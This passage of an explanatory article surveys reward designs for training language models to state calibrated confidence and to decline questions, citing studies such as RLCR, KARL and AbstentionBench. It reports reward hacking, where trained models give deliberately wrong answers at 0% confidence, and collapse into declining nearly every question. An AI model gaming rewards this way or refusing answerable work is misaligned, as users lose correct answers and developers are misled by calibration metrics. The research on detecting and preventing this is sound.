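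A model can also do well on the adjusted score with an uninformative strategy. If it words every answer so that readers give it a 50% chance, the gap is 0.5 at the extremes of confidence and zero in the middle, and averages 0.25. The model scores 0.75, higher than any result in the experiment, although its wording never changes. This doesn't weaken the finding that the tested models did badly, but a developer who trained on this score could end up with a model that says "perhaps" to everything. The relation between decisiveness and confidence should therefore be reported too.

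Faithful wording isn't necessarily accurate either. A model that repeats the same misconception in all twenty new answers has a measured confidence of 1, so it scores higher if it states the misconception without qualification. Yona and colleagues designed the score this way to compare wording with the model's own confidence rather than with outside facts. Calibration against right and wrong answers has to be tested separately.

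The models in that experiment are now several generations old, but *MetaFaith* (2025) found the same general failure to match wording to internal uncertainty. Yona and colleagues had concluded that prompts couldn't easily steer models towards faithful wording. The prompting method in *MetaFaith*, however, improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time. Together, the two results suggest that ordinary instructions do little but better-designed ones can help, although the 61% gain was the most favourable case.

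### How judges mark uncertain answers

A model that learns to express doubt accurately may score lower for doing so. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that language models used as judges are biased against answers that express uncertainty. Human judges were almost unaffected, with 87.3% accuracy on answers without uncertainty phrases and 87.0% on answers with phrases that weakened the claim. The human test used only 100 answers split into three groups, so it could have missed a modest bias, but it showed no sign of a large one.

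TruthfulQA's automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, had similar problems. It matched human ratings on 90% to 96% of answers from most models, but it tended to misclassify qualified answers. A companion judge for informativeness had a strong tendency to rate longer answers as informative. A model trained against both judges could raise its scores by writing long answers without qualifications.

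Language models can interpret hedged wording. When Yona and colleagues had Gemini Ultra rate phrases such as "highly likely", its ratings generally agreed with the probabilities that survey respondents gave them. But a judge can apparently interpret an expression of doubt correctly and still mark the answer down when asked whether it is right. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking first whether the claim is correct and then, separately, how certain the wording makes it sound.

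A claim-based score rewards vague and obvious statements because they are seldom false, while a judge biased against hedging rewards flat assertion. A reward that combines precision with a judge's preference may not cancel these biases, because the model could score well on both by stating safe claims confidently and leaving out anything it would have had to qualify.

### Wording that readers can use

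A developer can grade a long answer by how well it helps readers make forecasts, instead of grading its wording. Neil Band and colleagues proposed this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to write long answers with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and rewarded it when a reader of the answer could make well-calibrated forecasts on related questions. In both automatic and human evaluations, its answers were better calibrated than those of models trained for factuality, and about as accurate.

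This approach stops several of the empty strategies from raising a model's score. Blanket disclaimers, repeated claims and digressions about immigration law don't help a reader forecast one fact better than another. Leaving out a doubtful but relevant claim can lower the score, because a reader who sees "probably 1961" will forecast better than one who sees no date.

However, the reward depends on which questions the reader has to answer, so a true claim that is relevant to none of them adds no reward. Training also needs far more readings than people can supply, so a language model has to act as the reader. If that model interprets "likely" as 90% and people interpret it as 70%, training will fit the wording to the model instead of to people, and only a test with human readers would reveal the problem.

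## Training a model on its stated confidence

On short factual questions, a developer can reward stated confidence directly, without a reader in between. The model writes an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The reward is *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

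The standard reward for training models to reason gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of its confidence. Models trained this way tend to become overconfident. A natural response is to use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as the reward instead.

### Why rewarding confidence alone fails

A Brier-only reward is the negative of the Brier score, so higher is better. In the 100-question example, a model that states its confidence truthfully gets an average reward of −0.09 on a strong question and −0.16 on a weak one. But on any question, it can get 0, the highest possible reward, by writing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Stating 100% confidence in a right answer also gets 0, but the model has to know the answer.

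The Brier score is proper only when the answer is fixed. It gives a forecaster no reason to misstate the chance of rain, but a forecaster who could also control the weather would make the forecast come true. Similarly, training can change a model's answers as well as its stated confidence, so it can change how likely those answers are to be wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that already answered 63% of their test questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

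### Adding a reward for right answers

The usual remedy is to pay a point for a right answer as well. With *y* again as the outcome and *k* as the weight on the Brier term, the reward is

$$R = y - k(c-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *k*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²]. The best confidence is still *c* = *p*, and it earns

$$W(p) = p - kp(1-p)$$

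With *k* = 1, the expected score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so a better answer always scores higher. With *k* = 2, it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0 either way. When *p* is 0.2, a truthful attempt scores an average of 0.04 with *k* = 1 and −0.12 with *k* = 2, so doubling the weight makes giving up score higher than trying.

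Over all 100 questions with *k* = 1, the truthful model receives a reward of 50.2, and a model that deliberately answers the weak questions wrongly receives 48.6. With *k* = 2, the truthful model receives 38.4 and the deliberately wrong model receives 43.2, so the reward favours confidence reward hacking.

The logarithmic score is easier to exploit. If a right answer earns 1 + ln *c* and a wrong one ln(1 − *c*), the best expected reward is

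$$W(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This comes to −0.30 on a weak question. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a break-even point of about 0.65, below which a deliberately wrong answer earns more than a truthful attempt. The table compares the rewards, with truthful confidence in each case.

| Reward | Strong question (*p* = 0.9) | Weak question (*p* = 0.2) | Giving up pays when |
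|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.90 | 0.20 | never |
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.16 | *p* is below 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier, *k* = 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | never |
| Correctness plus Brier, *k* = 2 | 0.72 | −0.12 | *p* is below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.57 | −0.30 | *p* is below about 0.65 |

### The general conditions

Tan and colleagues call a reward non-hackable if it gives a model reason both to state its true confidence and to answer as well as it can. For smooth rewards, truthful confidence is the best policy only if

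$$p f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$$

for every *p*. It also follows that the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never increases.

The reward must also make effort worthwhile, so *W*(*p*) must never fall as *p* rises. When truthful confidence is the best policy, the slope of *W* is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), so a right answer must never earn a lower reward than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Because *f* never falls and *g* never rises, a developer only needs to check this at the lowest confidence the model can state.

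At 0% confidence with *k* = 1, right and wrong answers both receive 0, so the reward just passes. With *k* = 2, a right answer receives −1 and a wrong one 0, so the reward fails. Any positive weight up to 1 is safe. The log score fails at any positive weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, a large enough bonus for right answers makes the reward safe.

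A developer can still use the log score by giving it a small weight and setting a minimum confidence. In one version, Tan and colleagues set the weight to about 0.19 and the minimum confidence to 1/202, so the model never gains by giving up, whatever its confidence.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting these conditions is a weighted mixture of the threshold penalties for short answers, plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. Averaging the score that rewards refusals over all thresholds gives a rescaled version of the *k* = 1 reward.

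The weights determine whether the reward penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. The Brier term penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.5, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055 compared with stating 50%, while stating 30% lowers it by only 0.032. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more generally produced less overconfident models. Such a reward might suit medical advice, where a confident error can do more harm than unnecessary doubt.

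### Testing the reward with *k* = 1

Damani and colleagues call training with the *k* = 1 reward RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally a confidence score.

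The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Each HotpotQA test question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, correctness only | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
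| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But a model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error near zero, and its Brier score would be about 0.24. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned something useful, although 0.69 is still far from reliable.

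In a variant of the method, Damani and colleagues took the model trained on correctness and applied a Brier reward only to the text after its answer, so that training did not directly reward changing the answer. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, even though the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score 0.24, about what it would get by stating 62% confidence in every answer.

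The written analysis of doubts improved calibration, but less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR also improved calibration on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The gains varied between models in further HotpotQA experiments. ECE fell from 0.38 under correctness training to 0.09 under RLCR for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

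### When hacking appears

Damani and colleagues also trained models with the log score plus a reward for correctness. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. The log-trained model soon gave that answer almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The RLCR model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

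They found no sign of hacking when they trained with the log score on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, below RLCR's 62.1%, and ECE was 0.07. They concluded that hacking might not occur on many datasets and probably depends on the data and the size of the model.

Tan and colleagues did find hacking on practical datasets. They trained three small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and ran Qwen 2.5 3B on two versions of HotpotQA and two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. In one version, HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two source texts at random from each question, which made some questions much harder. Training on the Brier or log score alone again reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy when training also rewarded correct answers.

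| Accuracy, per cent | Correctness only | Brier, *k* = 1 | Brier, *k* = 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
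| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the *k* = 2 reward lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was choosing harder questions to answer wrongly. Hard questions lost the largest share of their right answers, but accuracy fell by the most percentage points on medium questions. The log score caused larger losses at every level, as its higher break-even point would suggest.

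The same *k* = 2 reward caused almost no loss of accuracy on BigMath but reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath-103K. By the end of some runs, the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Accuracy with the *k* = 1 reward stayed within about two points of correctness training throughout, and the log score with the smaller weight also showed no sign of hacking.

### Why the results differ between datasets

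The theory identifies the policy with the highest reward, but not whether training will find it. Part of the difference between datasets may come from how giving up on every question affects a model's reward. One can estimate this roughly by treating each group's accuracy under correctness training as the success probability of every question in it. With *k* = 2, truthful attempts then earn about 0.87 per question on easy BigMath problems and 0.38 on medium ones, so a model that gave up on all of them would lose substantial reward. On DeepMath-103K, truthful attempts earn 0.03 on easy problems and less than zero on the rest. By this estimate, a model could give up on every DeepMath problem and lose almost no reward, without learning which problems were hard.

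HotpotQA-Modified falls in between. Its values are about 0.16 on easy questions and negative on the others, and its losses were partial. The estimate is crude because each group mixes questions of different difficulty, which makes truthful attempts worth more than it suggests. It also doesn't explain the log score result on ordinary HotpotQA, where accuracy fell by just one point even though, by the same method, an attempt is worth only about 0.01 more than giving up.

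Training also can't reinforce the hack unless some of the sampled responses give up with low confidence. The prompt in the toy task described the hack, which may be why the model adopted it so quickly. A model trained on ordinary questions might rarely produce "Unknown" with 0% confidence by chance.

This could help explain why the two HotpotQA experiments with the log score disagree. Both teams trained on questions with missing evidence, but Damani and colleagues tested the log-trained model on questions with all the evidence present, where selective hacking would be harder to see. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model Tan and colleagues trained lost 42 points even on easy questions. Their model was also less than half the size of the one Damani and colleagues used and was trained with a somewhat different method, so the cause remains uncertain.

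Hacking can also occur without lowering accuracy much. The success rate on BigMath's hard problems averaged 32%, well below the break-even point for *k* = 2, but that average could combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it almost never solves. Giving up on a problem with a 2% chance of success barely lowers accuracy. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise during training while the model gives up on part of the dataset. A developer should therefore compare accuracy and refusals at each level of difficulty with those of a model trained on correctness alone.

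Even a non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold. The hybrid that penalises overconfidence more heavily meets every condition, but on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. This may be because the guarantee applies to the best policy, not to each step of training. With *k* = 1, a model that states 100% confidence on a question it rarely gets right earns −0.60 on average. Giving up earns 0, and lowering its confidence to 20% earns 0.04, so the model can get nearly all of the improvement without attempting the question. The hybrid penalises a confident error much more severely, which may push an overconfident model towards giving up before it learns to state lower confidence.

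### Penalising the absolute difference

A reward can also fail because its confidence term is improper. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers suggested by the user. The model's calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). In an appendix, Sahoo proposes a safeguard for future training but doesn't test it. The safeguard is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, multiplied by a weight *λ*.

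The penalty is smallest when confidence matches the outcome, which sounds right, but the model has to state its confidence before it knows the outcome. The expected difference is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)c$$

This is a straight line in *c*, so the model does best by stating 0% when *p* is below one half and 100% when *p* is above it. The forecaster who said rain was certain when the true chance was 70% was exploiting the same rule.

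In the 100-question example, a model trained with this penalty would learn to state 100% on the strong questions and 0% on the weak ones. Its average penalty would be 0.14, compared with 0.236 for truthful confidence, but its ECE would rise from zero to 0.14. Sahoo's version uses the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option instead of a number it writes. On a test with four options, the most probable option has a probability of at least 25%, so the lower extreme would be 25% instead of 0%, but the incentive is the same.

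Adding a point for right answers doesn't fix this. With *λ* = 1, the best expected reward is zero on every question where *p* is below one half, so the model gains nothing by trying to answer correctly. With a larger *λ*, it gains by deliberately answering wrong.

The absolute difference would be a reasonable penalty if the developer compared confidence with the success rate over many attempts at the same question, because the gap is then smallest near *c* = *p*. For a single right or wrong outcome, squaring the difference makes the penalty proper.

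Sahoo also suggests a limit on how much ECE may rise during training. This would catch a large increase in overconfidence, but a model could satisfy it by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### What a sound reward leaves unsolved

These rewards can only train a model's confidence to match the grader's verdicts. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 90% of one set of questions and 20% of another, the grader will accept 81.5% and 22% of its answers. Training will push the model's stated confidence towards the grader's acceptance rates instead of its true accuracy, and the model will then look perfectly calibrated on any test that uses the same grader. If the grader's errors favour certain answers, the model may also learn to prefer answers the grader accepts to answers that are right.

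Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact text match, so a right answer in different words could count as wrong. For mathematics, they found that grading errors could make training unstable, and they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation of their work. Most questions that people ask a chatbot are harder to grade than the ones in these studies.

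Calibration also transfers imperfectly to new subjects. On the six datasets outside its training, the RLCR model's average ECE was 0.21, much lower than that of the model trained for correctness but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. When the RLCR model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

Testing on a single outside dataset can hide this problem. The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every dataset. It appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, because all the models were right about 90% of the time on that test.

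A better average ECE can also hide worse answers. One version of the mathematics model first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis. Outside mathematics, it had the lowest ECE, 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues found that it often worked out the right answer and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. An added instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8% but also raised ECE to 0.21, so the change would have looked harmful to anyone checking only calibration.

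The *k* = 1 reward also gives little credit for progress on hard questions. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0 to 20% adds 0.04 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.36. With a reward for correctness alone, either improvement adds 0.20. A smaller weight reduces this imbalance. With *k* = 0.5, the first improvement adds 0.12 and the second adds 0.28. But this weight also halves the penalty for misstated confidence, so calibration may improve more slowly.

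Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks the information to answer should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0%. If the grader counts every "not enough information" reply as wrong, only the guess can earn a reward above zero. A developer who wants the model to decline such questions has to reward declining separately.

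## Training a model to decline

A developer who wants a model to decline can give it a reward of 1 for a right answer, *w* for a wrong one and *r* for declining. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Declining therefore pays when

$$p < \frac{r-w}{1-w}$$

As in the scoring of short answers, if a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is *r*, the reward for declining. If a wrong answer earns −1, the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. A perfectly rational model would decline exactly the questions where its confidence is below the threshold, but models in training often decline a different set.

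### A search agent that stopped answering

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia and answer questions that each required facts from several articles. The model could search for up to 20 turns before answering or replying "not enough information". A right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a separate reward encouraged good citations.

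They tried fixed refusal rewards from two starting points. In the from-scratch runs, reinforcement learning began with the ordinary model. In the warm-start runs, the model first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table shows averages over three test sets.

| Start | Refusal reward | Accuracy | Declined | Attempted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 0.493 | 0.017 | 0.500 |
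| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Warm | 0 | 0.552 | 0.012 | 0.559 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.239 | 0.649 |
| Warm | 0.4 | 0.469 | 0.338 | 0.708 |
| Warm | 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.747 |

With a refusal reward of 0.05, declining is the better choice only on questions the agent has less than a 5% chance of getting right. The agent trained from scratch declined 99.9% of questions anyway and earned about 0.05 per question, whereas the same model trained without a refusal reward learned to earn 0.49. It probably learned to decline because an untrained agent seldom completes a multi-step search, while a refusal takes one line and always earns a reward. Once the agent refuses nearly every time, it rarely makes the attempts it could learn from.

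The warm-started agent made a milder trade-off between accuracy and precision. A reward of 0.2 for declining raised its precision from 0.559 to 0.649 and cut its accuracy from 0.552 to 0.488. With a reward of 0.8, it kept answering some questions, although its average reward of 0.426 + 0.8 × 0.441 = 0.78 per question was slightly less than the 0.80 it would have received by declining everything. In these runs, the agent's starting ability predicted collapse into always declining better than which policy had the highest reward did.

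### How a tiny reward can dominate

The training method helps explain this. Zhang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with a group of 16 responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

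Suppose four responses decline for a reward of 0.05 and the other twelve are wrong. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the refusal reward were 0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. But if one of the twelve answers is right, the group average rises to 0.075, and a refusal worth 0.05 is now below average. A small refusal reward therefore strongly encourages refusal only in groups with no right answer.

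In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short factual questions. Among the groups of responses that affect how a model learns to decline, those with only wrong and declined responses were the most common. The researchers gave a reward of 1 for a right response, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong response. Llama's accuracy dropped early in training, and with a batch size of 64, the smallest they used, it soon declined every question. When that happens, all responses in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

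### How hard questions silence easy ones

A model can also learn to decline questions it answers well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain this with a short calculation. Let *m* be the expected score for answering when a wrong answer costs *λ* and a refusal earns 0. If the model answers with probability *P*, its expected reward is *Pm*. Training adjusts an internal number *v* that sets *P* through the logistic function, and the slope is

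$$\frac{d(Pm)}{dv} = P(1-P)\,m$$

In the 100-question example with *λ* = 3, answering is worth 0.6 on each of the 60 strong questions and −2.2 on each of the 40 weak ones. If every question had its own *v*, training would correctly raise it on the strong questions and lower it on the weak ones. But a model's willingness to answer depends partly on features that many questions share. If all 100 questions shared one *v*, the total pressure would be 60 × 0.6 − 40 × 2.2 = −52, and training would push the model to decline them all. The total reward would climb from −52 to 0, so the training curve would look like steady improvement. With *λ* = 1, the total would be +24, and training would push the model towards answering.

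The factor *P*(1 − *P*) then makes it hard for the model to recover. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so even a large gain from answering barely moves *v*. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the standard penalty's pull on *v* contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward's pull.

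They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

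A single run with the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps. It kept refusing for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered on many questions, so collapse isn't always permanent, but few developers would wait that long. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose on average. They also simplified the setup by making the model's first token either an answer marker or a refusal marker, and refusals in free text may behave differently.

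### A refusal reward that depends on difficulty

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to set the refusal reward separately for each question. They first train a version of the agent without any refusal reward and use it to estimate the chance of success, *p̂*, on every training question. They count any estimate below 5% as 5%, so that very hard questions don't make refusing too attractive. The base refusal reward is then

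$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \hat{p}^{\,\gamma}$$

The exponent *γ*, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it reduces the reward for refusing on every question. In the 100-question example with *γ* = 0.2, answering earns 0.9 on a strong question and 0.2 on a weak one, while refusing earns 0.02 and 0.28. The model therefore does best by answering the strong questions and refusing the weak ones. Answering and refusing earn the same reward at a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% when *γ* = 1.

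The next step adjusts the refusal reward to keep the agent from declining too often. For each batch of questions, the average of the base rewards serves as the expected refusal rate. If the agent declines more often than that, the refusal reward falls on all questions, down to −1 if it declines everything, and if it declines less often, the reward rises towards 1. A running average, rounded to fixed steps, keeps the reward from changing sharply with each batch. An agent that drifts towards total refusal soon earns a lower reward for refusing than for a wrong answer, which pushes it to attempt answers again.

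The brake can also block useful refusals. In the 100-question example, the expected refusal rate is only 12%. If the model declined all 40 weak questions, the reward for declining would drop from 0.28 to about −0.13, and guessing would get a higher reward. The courage factor therefore controls both how often the model declines and which questions it declines.

With a warm start and *γ* = 0.2, the agent trained with the difficulty-dependent reward reached a precision of 0.662 and an accuracy of 0.529, declining 19% of questions. It answered 28% of questions wrong, close to the 27% under a fixed reward of 0.2, but got four percentage points more right. When trained from scratch, where every positive fixed reward had failed, it reached an accuracy of 0.459 and a precision of 0.591. The value of *γ* still matters, because training from scratch with *γ* = 1 gave an accuracy of 0.322 and a precision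 of 0.475, both lower than with no refusal reward.

These results come from one 7B model and one family of search questions. The value 0.2 was the best of six on the same test sets used to report the result, which slightly favours it. The reported warm-start runs include no fixed reward between 0 and 0.2, which might have closed part of the gap. Most of the drop in accuracy was on one test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 0.591 to 0.508. Accuracy on MuSiQue stayed level.

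### Medical questions and open-ended mathematics

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as an option. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a fixed reward that differed between runs. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined.

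| Refusal reward | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite went from never declining to always declining within a fairly narrow range of refusal rewards. This looks like the search agent's collapse, but Granite gave up very little reward. At a refusal reward of 0.3, declining everything earns 0.30 per question, and the version of Granite trained with a refusal reward of 0 would have earned only about 0.32. The model was right less than half the time before training, so a 65% threshold meant it should decline nearly everything. In this case the developer would need to change the reward, because better training could hardly raise the score.

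Qwen was more accurate to begin with and kept answering. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 27% before training to 10%, while its right answers fell from 65% to 48%. Declining the same number of questions at random would have been worse, leaving about 41% right and 17% wrong. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to ten points, but the trend across rewards is too large to be chance.

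On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, training did not teach Granite to decline. Before training, the model declined only 0.03% of them, even when the prompt offered the option, so training had almost no refusals to reinforce. After training with a refusal reward of −0.25, it declined none, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to decline before reinforcement learning, by replacing a random 30% of the answers in its supervised training data with "I don't know". With a refusal reward of −0.5, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. The model trained without this step got 66% right and 34% wrong. The step therefore reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31, about what one would expect from teaching the model to refuse regardless of what it knows. The paper describes the result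 as halving the errors for a modest loss of accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained model.

### Reasoning training and the loss of refusals

The standard reward in reasoning training gives no credit for a refusal, so it encourages guessing, as an accuracy score does. Several studies found that training with this reward makes refusals rarer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and some leave out necessary facts, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks about a dose. The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its refusals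 either did not improve or got worse.

Those two models had learned from written examples of reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of rewards. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its refusals of unanswerable questions mostly improved through the earlier stages, then worsened after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

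The models often seemed to detect the problem, since their written reasoning expressed doubt before they gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't report it. If so, training has suppressed refusal more than the ability to recognize unsolvable problems, which makes a remedy more plausible.

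In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary correctness training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded "I don't know" on those problems only. Refusals on the unanswerable word problems rose to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced some models' accuracy more. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

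The same model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although it had been trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't report how often it declined answerable factual questions, and a model that declined every factual question would score 100%.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data doesn't work reliably either. When Zhang and colleagues made them 30% of the training set, the search agent they trained from scratch declined 52% of test questions and its accuracy fell to 0.305. The warm-started agent declined 2%.

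The models in these studies are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks that involve using software tools. In each pair, the model should carry out one task and decline the other, which contains a single change that makes it wrong to act. A model passes only if it gets both right, so always refusing scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 passed fewer than half. Skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining.

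### What separates success from collapse

The starting model has to produce both right answers and refusals. The from-scratch search agent probably had too few right answers, and Granite had too few refusals in mathematics. Gao and colleagues ran into both problems. Their method, KARL, rewards refusing only if none of the sampled responses to a question is right, and otherwise penalises it as heavily as a wrong answer. In a first stage, it rewards only right answers on half the questions. If none of the samples for one of those questions is right, the model isn't trained towards refusing. When they used that simpler reward on all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped refusing, and the second stage couldn't bring refusals back because there were none to reward.

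The table compares KARL against a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. The fixed reward comes from TruthRL, an earlier method.

| Per cent | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
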